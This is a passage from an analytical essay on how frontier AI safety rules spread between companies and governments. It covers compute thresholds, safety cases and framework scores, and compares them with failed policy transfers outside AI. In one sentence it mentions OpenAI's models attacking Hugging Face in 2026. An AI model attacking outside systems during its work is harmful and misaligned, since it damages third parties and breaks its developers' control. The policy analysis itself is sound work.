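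Senator Wiener announced his expanded bill two days later, too soon for his staff to have drafted it in response. If Anthropic influenced that version, it probably did so in earlier conversations. The company later supported SB 53.

Critics object that companies end up writing rules they already meet, because a law that requires a developer to follow its own framework lets the developer decide how demanding the law will be. If existing frameworks are weak, they argue, the law makes weak practice official and reduces the pressure for anything stronger, since legislators can point to a law that companies obey.

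CSIS cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the best company scored only 34% for the maturity of its risk management. SB 53 overrides local regulation of frontier models. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that transparency alone was not enough, noting that several companies had that year reported higher risks of biological misuse or discovered people using their models for cyberattacks.

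The EU code has a subtler form of the same problem because it defines "best practice" as whatever developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If they all lowered their standards, best practice would fall too. The code partly avoids this by also requiring "state of the art" evaluations, and it defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology. Researchers outside the companies can therefore raise that standard.

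Industry opposition is the best evidence that companies did not simply write the rules. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Meta had published its own safety framework in February 2025 but refused to sign the EU code that July, arguing that the code went far beyond the AI Act. Companies would have little reason to resist rules that only described what they were already doing. Even a rule that only requires companies to keep their own promises constrains them, because they can no longer break those promises quietly.

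That loss of freedom could lead developers to promise less, because a state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. A company could be fined up to $1 million per violation for missing a target that a less ambitious company never set. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal documents separate from their own frameworks, although the different definitions in each law would be enough to explain it. SB 53 requires a large developer to justify any material change to its framework, but doesn't stop it from weakening the framework.

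In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

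The 2026 draft fits the critics' argument better than the 2025 framework did. Anyone could read and criticise the framework, and SB 53 went further on security. The draft reached legislators before the public could see it, and it would have limited what other governments could require. Neither fact about the draft shows that Anthropic acted only in its own interest, since a company can sincerely prefer a single national law.

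### Back down to companies: the British paper

The British government passed on company practices before any legislature acted. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) appeared on 27 October, days before the Bletchley summit and less than six weeks after Anthropic's first framework. It listed nine processes gathered from companies, academics and civil society, six of which came from the commitments that companies had made that July. The government called the list a potential menu and stressed that it was not mandating any combination of the processes.

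The first item was "responsible capability scaling", a name close to that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under it, developers would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic had adopted its policy in September, and by the end of October a government was suggesting the same approach to the whole industry.

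The paper also went beyond existing company policies by suggesting that developers tell governments when a model reached a threshold, define thresholds so that different observers would agree on whether a model had crossed one, and let outside evaluators test models without safeguards. The EU code includes the last suggestion, but its drafters may not have taken it from Britain, because independent researchers had their own reasons to ask for it.

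It is harder to show that the paper changed what companies did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within seven months of it, but they already had Anthropic's example to follow. At the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, companies promised much of what the paper had listed as options. When a company adopts a practice that a government suggested and had itself taken from a rival company, there is little evidence of whether the government or the rival persuaded it.

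### The path of the safety case

The safety case came from outside AI. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry used such arguments for decades. After an explosion on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore oil and gas, and regulations required them from 1992. An operator had to convince the regulator that its installation was safe, not just follow a list of rules.

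Safety cases suit AI because nobody can yet write a complete list of tests for a model. A developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it can't give meaningful help to an attacker, and support the claim with evaluations and evidence that the testers elicited its full abilities. A reviewer can then challenge each step. If the elicitation was poor, the argument fails even if every test result is accurate.

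Britain's 2023 paper already suggested that developers justify why a training run would not create unacceptable risk. It also suggested "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard from British industrial safety law, as a possible limit on the remaining risk. In 2024 the British institute began developing safety cases for AI, and its researchers published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

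From there the idea spread to companies and to other governments' advisers. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 called for safety cases before the company deployed models with certain dangerous abilities. That June, the California working group wrote that making developers' safety cases transparent would be valuable, although SB 53 does not require developers to produce them. The EU code calls for much the same thing, though its main commitments do not use the term. Before releasing a model, a developer has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

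OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, together with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. By then the company could have taken the idea from Britain, from Google DeepMind or from the code, which it had signed. The timing also fits two other pressures. The EU's enforcement powers had begun on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with its models' attack on Hugging Face. The company may have learned from its own failures that passing a set of tests was not enough. However, OpenAI does not need a regulator to accept its safety cases, as an offshore operator does.

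### The people who carried the practices

Organisations and individuals moved these ideas between companies and governments. METR developed the framework from an idea into Anthropic's first version, and a new company or legislative aide can easily see what is normal from METR's lists of common elements. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and later joined the American AI Safety Institute.

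Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. It publishes its members' shared views on frameworks and evaluations. These publications can spread a practice among companies and give governments a single industry account of what is feasible. Legislators should probably read that account differently from METR's, because the Forum's members will have to obey any law that results.

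Experts also carried ideas between texts. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and, shortly after Newsom vetoed it, began chairing the EU code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up the British institute, was a vice-chair of the same group, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of another. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the code's transparency group and a co-author of the California working group's report. If these experts brought evidence with them, the practices spread partly by learning. They may also have brought a shared professional idea of what a responsible developer does, which DiMaggio and Powell would call normative pressure.

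### Did the rules evolve together?

Shared experts are part of the evidence for the CSIS view that the European and American rules evolved together. CSIS adds that some of the advocacy groups involved had the same philanthropic funders. The timing is consistent with this view. Wiener expanded SB 53 on 9 July 2025, and the Commission released the final code on 10 July, according to CSET. His staff could not have copied the expanded bill from the final code, but earlier drafts were already public. Legislators kept amending the bill until September, so the final code could still have influenced the version that became law.

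Almost any resemblance between two texts fits the idea, so testing it requires asking what evidence would contradict it.

Among the American states, influence after September 2025 ran mostly from California outwards. CSIS calls this a "lock-in effect", and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. Between the United States and the EU, influence seems to have run both ways. EU negotiators used the American executive order's compute threshold as a benchmark, and the Assembly committee's analysis lists the EU AI Act among the inspirations for SB 53. The committee's analysis conflicts with any reading of CSIS that denies European influence altogether.

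Similar rules in a country without these experts and companies would also count against the CSIS view, because they would suggest that drafters facing the same problem reach the same answer independently. CSIS says voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent from the process, so a law written there could test this, but only if its drafters had not read the published texts, which is unlikely.

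The scope of the rules fits poorly with a strong version of the thesis. The California working group's report, which Bommasani co-wrote, pointed to the EU's approach, which starts from a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and lets officials consider other measures. Legislators instead chose 10²⁶ and let the state's technology department only recommend changes each year. Rules about procedure, such as publishing a framework, converged much more than rules about which companies and harms the law covers. Perhaps legislators defer to experts on how to manage a risk but decide for themselves whom to regulate.

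Comparing dated drafts could test this more directly. If shared experts spread the rules, a new clause should tend to appear on both sides of the Atlantic within months when the same person worked on both texts, and less often otherwise. If companies spread them, the clauses that spread should be those that companies had endorsed, regardless of who drafted them.

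## Copying the wrong feature: cases from outside AI

A practice can spread to dozens of places and work in only a few of them, often because adopters copy the parts that are easy to see, such as a document, a building, an organisation chart or a published number, without the parts that make it effective. Those are more often habits, incentives or skills, which adopters have to develop themselves.

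Adopters often drop parts of a practice without harm, and sometimes improve it by doing so. Dropping a part is a mistake if it was producing the result they wanted. Emulation makes this mistake more likely, but adopters who sincerely want results make it too.

### Three kinds of failed transfer

Dolowitz and Marsh call a failed policy transfer uninformed if the borrower knew too little about the policy, incomplete if the borrower left out elements that had made it succeed, and inappropriate if the borrower overlooked differences between the two settings.

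Britain's Child Support Agency shows signs of all three. It opened in 1993 to make parents who lived apart from their children pay towards their upkeep, which had been the job of the courts and the social security department. *The British Child Support Agency* (Dolowitz, 2001) traces it to the American child support system, whose key elements Margaret Thatcher's government borrowed. The British paid particular attention to Wisconsin's programme, which set payments as a fixed share of the absent parent's income and had employers deduct the money from wages.

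| Type of failure | Sign of it in the Child Support Agency |
|---|---|
| Uninformed | Wisconsin had used its formula and wage deductions across the whole state only since 1987, so there were about three years of results when Britain announced its plan in 1990. |
| Incomplete | American families on welfare kept the first $50 of each month's payment. British mothers on Income Support, the main benefit for people without work, lost a pound of benefit for every pound the father paid. |
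| Inappropriate | British courts had encouraged "clean break" divorces, in which a father might give up his share of the house and pay little maintenance. The new formula at first ignored these settlements. |

The missing $50 probably mattered a good deal. A mother on Income Support gained nothing if the father paid, and the father could see that his money went to the Treasury, so neither had much reason to help the agency. Britain also copied the idea of a formula but not the simplicity that made Wisconsin's easy to run. Wisconsin's officials needed to know little more than a parent's income and number of children, whereas British staff could need up to a hundred pieces of information for one case.

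The political scientists Oliver James and Martin Lodge object that labels like these redescribe a failure without explaining it. Every transfer is incomplete, since no government copies everything, and every borrower could have known more. If an analyst decides which omissions were "crucial" only after the policy has failed, "it failed because the transfer was incomplete" means little more than "it failed". Such a label explains a failure only if analysts can apply it before they know the outcome and it fits failed transfers better than successful ones.

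In 2003 Britain replaced the formula with a simple percentage of income, much closer to Wisconsin's, which partly tested whether the complicated formula was the main cause of the agency's troubles. The troubles continued, partly because a new computer system worked badly, and in 2006 the government decided to replace the agency. This does not rule out the original formula as the main cause, since the agency by then had years of arrears and little public trust. But it supports Dolowitz's conclusion that transfer from the United States was an important but only partial explanation.

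### Form without function

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) asks how governments in poor countries can go through decades of reform and gain so little ability to run schools, courts and budgets. Part of its answer is isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation takes on the outward form of a working institution without its function. The paper builds on DiMaggio and Powell's account of why organisations become alike, but stresses that the form can hide the failure. This may keep a government from noticing that a borrowed institution doesn't work and changing it.

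In the Solomon Islands, a foreign mission to restore justice after the violence of the early 2000s spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse and jail. The courts used the courthouse twice in its first year. Magistrates seldom visited, officials were paid only when funds were available, and the backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

Mozambique's case is less obvious, because much of its reform was real. Donors assessing public budgeting rated its system above those of all other African countries except South Africa and Mauritius. It averaged a B on the indicators for laws and formal procedures, but a C on those for what officials do with them. The budget documents were exemplary, but it was hard to find out how ministries spent the money. Officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

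Mimicry persists because organisations and their donors benefit from it. An organisation can justify itself by showing results or by pointing out that it follows a model that worked elsewhere. If its funders accept the second justification, copying takes less effort and carries less risk. Staff are less likely to be blamed when an approved procedure fails than when something new does. Donors have similar incentives, since they can report money spent, training sessions held and reforms under way at the end of each year, whether or not any court hears more cases.

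It is uncertain how much of the failure mimicry explains. Pritchett and colleagues calculate how long countries would take to catch up with Singapore at their average pace of improvement since independence. On a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar had reached 2.5 after sixty years. That is a gain of 0.025 a year, so the remaining 7.5 points would take 300 years. For the fifteen weakest countries, the average across three such scales is 672 years. The calculation assumes that every country started from the bottom and improved at a constant rate. It shows only that progress was slow, which war or poverty could also explain, and the case for mimicry rests mainly on examples that Pritchett and colleagues chose.

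They also describe premature load bearing, which means asking a new system to do too much too soon. Suppose that a finance ministry with ten trained accountants adopts a budgeting system designed for a hundred. The accountants cannot do everything the rules require, so they complete the forms that auditors check and handle the rest informally. The ministry now has a habit of ignoring its own rules, which may be harder to fix than having no rules. The failure also discredits the reform among the politicians who backed it, and staff lose the chance to learn on tasks they could have managed.

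The usual remedies can leave the load where it was:

- A better policy fails too if it is equally hard to carry out.
- Training helps, but often by less than the gap between what the staff can do and what the rules demand.
- A separate unit for the donor's own project may succeed, but only by using money or skilled people that the rest of the system doesn't have.
- Extra money goes into the same organisation, because its structure matches one that is known to work in Denmark.

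Asking for less at first would often work better, but Pritchett and colleagues note that reformers and donors find it professionally unattractive.

Some things can be copied safely. A cheap vaccine works much the same way everywhere, so there is little reason to reinvent it. The warning against copying applies mainly to services that depend on many face-to-face encounters in which staff use their own judgement. Many practices have elements of both, so it is not always clear in advance whether one can be copied safely.

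### A checklist in eight hospitals

The surgical safety checklist is a good test because researchers have measured patient outcomes before and after hospitals adopted it. The World Health Organization's (WHO) version has 19 items and fits on one page. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are physical steps, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the first cut. Others are conversations, in which team members introduce themselves and the surgeon describes what might go wrong.

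Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications fell by similar amounts in richer and poorer countries. The death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the richer ones, but only the fall in the poorer countries was statistically significant.

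The hospitals received much more than a sheet of paper. Each had a local leader and the support of its management. The researchers told each hospital where its care had fallen short, trained its staff and visited. Each also had to introduce regular team briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, which none of the eight had formally held before. The researchers could not measure how often teams held these meetings, which may have been an important part of the intervention.

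Hospitals and governments adopted the checklist quickly. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of the study's publication, and by 2014 almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide had used the checklist or expressed interest in it.

### The same checklist in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used the mandate as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, it compared a three-month period ending three months before the hospital adopted the checklist with one beginning three months after. More than a third of the hospitals started using the checklist in April 2010.

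| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Comparison | Same hospitals, before and after | Same hospitals, before and after |
| Team training | Part of the programme | Not formally required |
| Use of the checklist | Researchers recorded six safety steps | Hospitals reported their own use, at 98% or more after June 2010 |

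Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The estimated odds of death after hospitals adopted the checklist were 0.91 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The data are therefore compatible with the checklist preventing a fifth of deaths or none, but not half. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting it, and three had significantly more.

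### Why the results differ

The checklist's effect may have been smaller than the 2009 result suggested. The result was based on just under 60 deaths before the checklist and just over 30 after, with no comparison group. Staff may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate this from the effect of the checklist, though results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room.

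The results for individual hospitals show how hard it is to identify the cause. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Better use of antibiotics is a believable explanation for that drop. But at one hospital in a richer country, staff completed all six recorded safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new briefings could explain this, but so could chance, extra attention or something unrelated to the checklist.

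Ontario's study had no comparison group either. Urbach and colleagues argued that surgery tends to become safer over time, which should have made the checklist look better than it was. They also pointed out that no randomised trial had shown the checklist to work. A year later, Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals in which complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but deaths overall did not fall significantly. So weak design probably exaggerated the effect reported in 2009 but does not explain all of it.

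Ontario's low death rate before the checklist is a poor explanation for why it improved less than the eight hospitals. The rate was less than half theirs, but the two are not directly comparable, because 61% of Ontario's operations were on patients who went home the same day, against about 10% in the eight hospitals. Among patients who stayed in hospital, Ontario's rate was higher, at 1.71% against 1.5%, and its fall to 1.58% was not significant. Ontario's hospitals may still have been doing more of the listed steps already, which the Ontario study did not measure. A Chilean study, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, found nearly 30% lower odds of death after a hospital adopted the checklist, and suggests that it may help most where care has not yet reached a high standard.

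The remaining explanation is paper compliance, in which staff record a checklist as done without properly using it. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, thought Ontario's near-perfect figures implausible, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Nobody filmed the Ontario operations, but *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared medical records with video of 45 gynaecological operations in a Copenhagen operating room in 2021. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, while the video showed 47%. The check before the first cut had eight items and typically took about 40 seconds. Across the three checks, an average of about a quarter of the people in the room carried on with other tasks.

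The researchers counted an item as done only if someone mentioned it aloud at the right time, so a nurse's silent check of a patient's allergies did not count. The rule is strict, but the checklist informs the whole team by having people speak aloud.

Careful use of the checklist is associated with better results. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower when the list was complete and no lower when it was partly complete. Most of that gap must have other causes, since teams rushing to save a dying patient are less likely to finish the checklist, and no checklist is likely to prevent three-quarters of surgical deaths.

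Even so, partial use could produce Ontario's result. Suppose that a full checklist prevents 25% of deaths, a partial one prevents none, and Ontario's teams completed it as often as the Dutch ones, 39% of the time. The death rate would fall by about 10% (0.25 × 0.39), from 0.71% to 0.64%. Urbach and colleagues observed 0.65%, and their study could not reliably distinguish a fall of that size from no change. The 25% is a guess, so this shows only that the checklist could work when teams use it fully and still appear not to work in Ontario.

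### Hospitals that had help

If shallow use was the problem, programmes that support hospitals should do better than mandates. South Carolina's hospital association and researchers from Harvard invited every hospital in the state to join a voluntary programme, which Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* describes as having twelve steps. Decisions in Dentistry's *Study Finds Surgical Checklists Improve Care* (2017) reports that the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 at the 14 hospitals that took part, and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% at the other 44.

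The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study, but the hospitals chose whether to take part. Those motivated enough to finish a twelve-step programme may have been improving in other ways. Scotland's programme avoids that problem because it covered every acute hospital. According to the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, deaths among surgical patients fell much faster while hospitals were introducing the checklist than before, with no such improvement among patients who had no surgery. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety strategy, so it may explain only part of the improvement.

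Support such as team training, monitoring and coaching does not always help. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme that provided all three. The death rate was 0.9% before the programme and 1.0% after it. Infections after bowel surgery fell by about half, but the overall infection rate hardly changed.

A checklist that teams really use probably makes surgery somewhat safer, but by much less than the 2009 study suggested. Shallow use is the most likely reason that Ontario gained so little, although nobody has direct evidence of how its teams used the list. The ministry's measure could not have detected shallow use, because a hospital whose teams ticked every box without talking would have reported the same 98% as one that did everything properly. Ontario also seems to have taken evidence seriously. The ministry acted on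 a study in a leading journal and followed the WHO's advice on implementation, and 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of special programme or training to introduce the checklist.

### Three questions to ask before copying

These cases suggest a test for anyone about to adopt a practice from elsewhere:

1. What mechanism produced the original result?
2. Which features of the practice carry that mechanism?
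3. If those features were missing, would the adopter notice?

An adopter can ask all three questions in advance, which partly answers James and Lodge's objection. The answers amount to a prediction. If the payment that reached the family was essential to American child support, a scheme without it should collect less. A scheme that collected just as much without it would show that the payment was not essential.

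| Practice | Likely mechanism | Features that carry it | Would the adopter notice their absence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child support formula | Parents have a reason to cooperate, and staff can process cases quickly | Money that reaches the child, a simple calculation | Yes, from arrears and complaints, but only after launch |
| Courthouse in the Solomon Islands | Someone hears and decides cases | Regular visits by magistrates, officials who receive their pay | Yes, from the backlog, if funders look at it and not at the building |
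| Surgical checklist | Patients get antibiotics on time, and the team shares what it knows | The timing of the dose, a real pause to talk | For antibiotics, yes, if the hospital checks its drug records; for the pause, not from self-reported use |

Asking which features matter helps an adopter separate what it has to copy from what it can change. Pritchett and colleagues point out that many rich countries run most schools through a large ministry, while the Netherlands pays for pupils to attend schools their parents choose. Dutch pupils do as well as the average in those countries or slightly better. A government that copied the organisation chart of a successful neighbour's ministry would be copying something good schools don't need.

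An adopter can check whether it would notice a hollow version of the practice by imagining one and asking which of its own measurements would change. If none would, it needs another measure before it starts. The Copenhagen hospital found its gap by checking the same operations in two independent ways. That took three researchers and a camera system, but a hospital could get some of the benefit by having someone from another department watch a few operations a month, without announcing which.

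The mechanism is often the hardest to establish. Haynes and colleagues could not say how the checklist had worked, even after a careful study. An adopter who doesn't know the mechanism can copy more than seems necessary, including the training and the local leader, and drop parts later while watching the results. It can also pay for results directly. Under a scheme called Cash on Delivery, donors and a government agree on a target, such as the number of children who finish school, and the donors pay after an outside body has verified the progress. The government can choose any method it likes, so it gains nothing by copying the outward form of Denmark's institutions.

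Paying for results works only if the results come soon enough and often enough to measure. Ontario recorded about 700 deaths in three months, which was still too few to detect a modest improvement. When a practice is meant to prevent rare disasters, the adopter has to check directly for the features that make it work.

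## Copying the wrong feature: cases from AI

Nobody has measured the harm AI models do before and after a safety practice came into use, as researchers did with deaths in surgery. For AI, the first of the three questions therefore has to be how a practice's designers expected it to prevent harm. The other two are the same as for a hospital. They ask which features that mechanism depends on, and whether an adopter would notice if those features were missing.

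### A number just above the largest models

Legislators who want to regulate only dangerous models need someone to test which models are dangerous. Training computation offered a substitute for these tests. Models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks, which is why Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy for ability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds practical reasons: regulators can count computation and detect large training runs, and only a few companies make the chips.

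When President Joe Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, no known model had reached its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about half as many, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The reporting duty would therefore fall on the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody could predict. Biden told the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions and keep them up to date, and the 10²⁶ threshold applied only until it did. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

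The table follows the threshold through the main texts that CSIS compared.

| Text | Training threshold | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ | Training cost of at least $100 million; lower limits for fine-tuned models |
| EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | 10²⁵ | Officials can designate smaller models |
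| New York RAISE Act, earlier version | 10²⁶ | Training cost of at least $100 million; $5 million for distilled models |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act (final), Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Developer revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| Michigan H.B. 4668, pending in mid-2026 | None | $5 million spent on the model and $100 million on all models in a year |

None of the later texts kept the lower limit for biological models. Legislators in three states wrote the provisional figure into statute.

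The EU's threshold served a different purpose from the American one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a threshold above the largest existing models catches abilities that are hard to predict, while one level with them catches models that may already be dangerous. In 2023 the American threshold was above the largest models and the EU's was level with them. By September 2025, when California adopted the American figure of 10²⁶, at least two models had passed it, so it was no longer above the largest existing models.

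### How a small model becomes powerful

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, gives the small model much of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the computation. New York's drafters probably wrote a separate limit for distilled models for this reason, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that had reportedly cost $6 million. CSIS thinks they later removed the limit because they saw that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models that a rule about distillation would not cover.

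Fine-tuning, one of those techniques, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Illinois law counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold, but this makes little difference. Fine-tuning a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train raises the total to at most about 2.02 × 10²⁵.

The largest gap is computation at the time of use, which researchers call inference. A model that can spend longer on a question, for instance by writing out its reasoning or trying many answers, often does better. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computation, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

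effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, uses 10,000 times the usual computation for each answer, it performs like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸ operations, more than six times the threshold. This calculation counts each of the four extra orders of magnitude as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training computation (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). The factor of 0.7 is uncertain, and estimates in the studies behind it range from 0.5 to 1, which would put the model between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸.

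Someone has to pay for the extra computation every time, and many techniques eventually stop improving with more of it. It helps most on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Unfortunately, hacking is one of these tasks, because it is easy to tell whether an attack worked, and cyberattacks are among the harms the state laws were written to prevent.

Training computation is still linked to a model's ability, but less closely than before. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that improvements increasingly came from techniques developers apply after the initial training, but that larger training runs still made models better. The laws do not yet reflect this change. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference.

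Adding inference to the threshold would be awkward. A model's training is finished when the developer releases it, but each user decides how much computation to spend on an answer, so the law would have to regulate uses of a model as well as the model itself. One fix Ord suggests is to keep the 10²⁶ threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to make good use of extra inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

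### Which models the thresholds catch

By the estimates CSIS used in May 2026, the three models above 10²⁶ were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, all released in 2025. The list did not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Mythos may well be above the line, but Anthropic does not publish how much computation it uses. The company had already written a document for its legal duties in December 2025, which suggests that it expected the laws to apply to it. Some models released later in 2026 have probably crossed the line too.

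Outsiders have trouble counting the models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Kumar and Manning counted about thirty in April 2025, and CSIS counted about eighteen a year later, although both relied on Epoch AI's data. A model's training computation cannot fall, so the difference must come from revised estimates or different rules about what to include. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores as high as those of the weakest models known to be above the threshold. It was inferring computation from ability, while the laws use computation as a proxy for ability. Developers know their own figures, but a regulator who doubted them might have to use Epoch AI's method.

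A fixed threshold will also cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. A threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that Bengio supported a revision that would also let developers argue that a particular model is not dangerous. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) predicted that tens of models would pass the threshold within months and reported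 that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

### The defence of a crude filter

Critics such as the computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, object that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Defenders of the threshold can accept this, because in their view it only decides which models deserve a closer look. A law can also use it to impose duties before there is a model to test, since a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it begins. Counting computation also costs little, and the threshold exempts the great majority of developers.

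A compute threshold used as a first filter makes two kinds of mistake. It gives the developers of some harmless models extra paperwork, and it misses dangerous models that fall below it, which then go unregulated unless officials have another way to cover them, as they do in the EU. Using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train a model creates only a presumption that it poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate other models using criteria in an annex to the AI Act (European Commission, 2025). According to its guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate a small distilled model that turned out to be good at hacking.

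State legislators copied a threshold but not a power like the EU's to cover models that fall below it. California's legislators considered a weaker version of that power and dropped it. The threshold is therefore the states' only filter, and a legislature would have to pass a new law to reach a dangerous model below it. The EU's version is better designed, but it works only if someone is studying models below the threshold.

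### Sixty-five criteria for a safety framework

A safety framework is supposed to settle hard decisions early, when no launch is at stake, so that it is harder to change them unnoticed later, when a model is ready and rivals are close behind. For this to work, the thresholds must be definite enough that people can agree on whether a model has crossed one, the safeguards must be specific, and someone outside the team that wants to launch must be able to object.

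*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) examined how far the twelve published frameworks do this. The team scored every company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, grouped into four areas of equal weight. A framework scored 0 on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, and phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm commitments. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

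Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and eight of the twelve scored 20% or less.

| Area | Median company | Highest-scoring company | All the best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
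| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Many of the weakest items are the ones that would carry the mechanism:

- Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%.
- No company said how likely a harm of a given size would have to be before it became unacceptable.
- The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%.
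- No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.
- No company set a firm numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that get through.
- Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight on having an executive responsible for risk.

A company could publish a framework with all these gaps and still satisfy anyone who only asked whether it had a framework. The company itself might not notice the gaps, because it is never clear when a threshold such as "meaningful uplift" has failed.

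A company that adopted the best existing version of every practice would score 54%, three times the median (last column of the table). This figure is probably a little too high, because taking the best of twelve scores for each criterion also favors scores that graders mistakenly set too high. No one has shown that the practices would work together, either.

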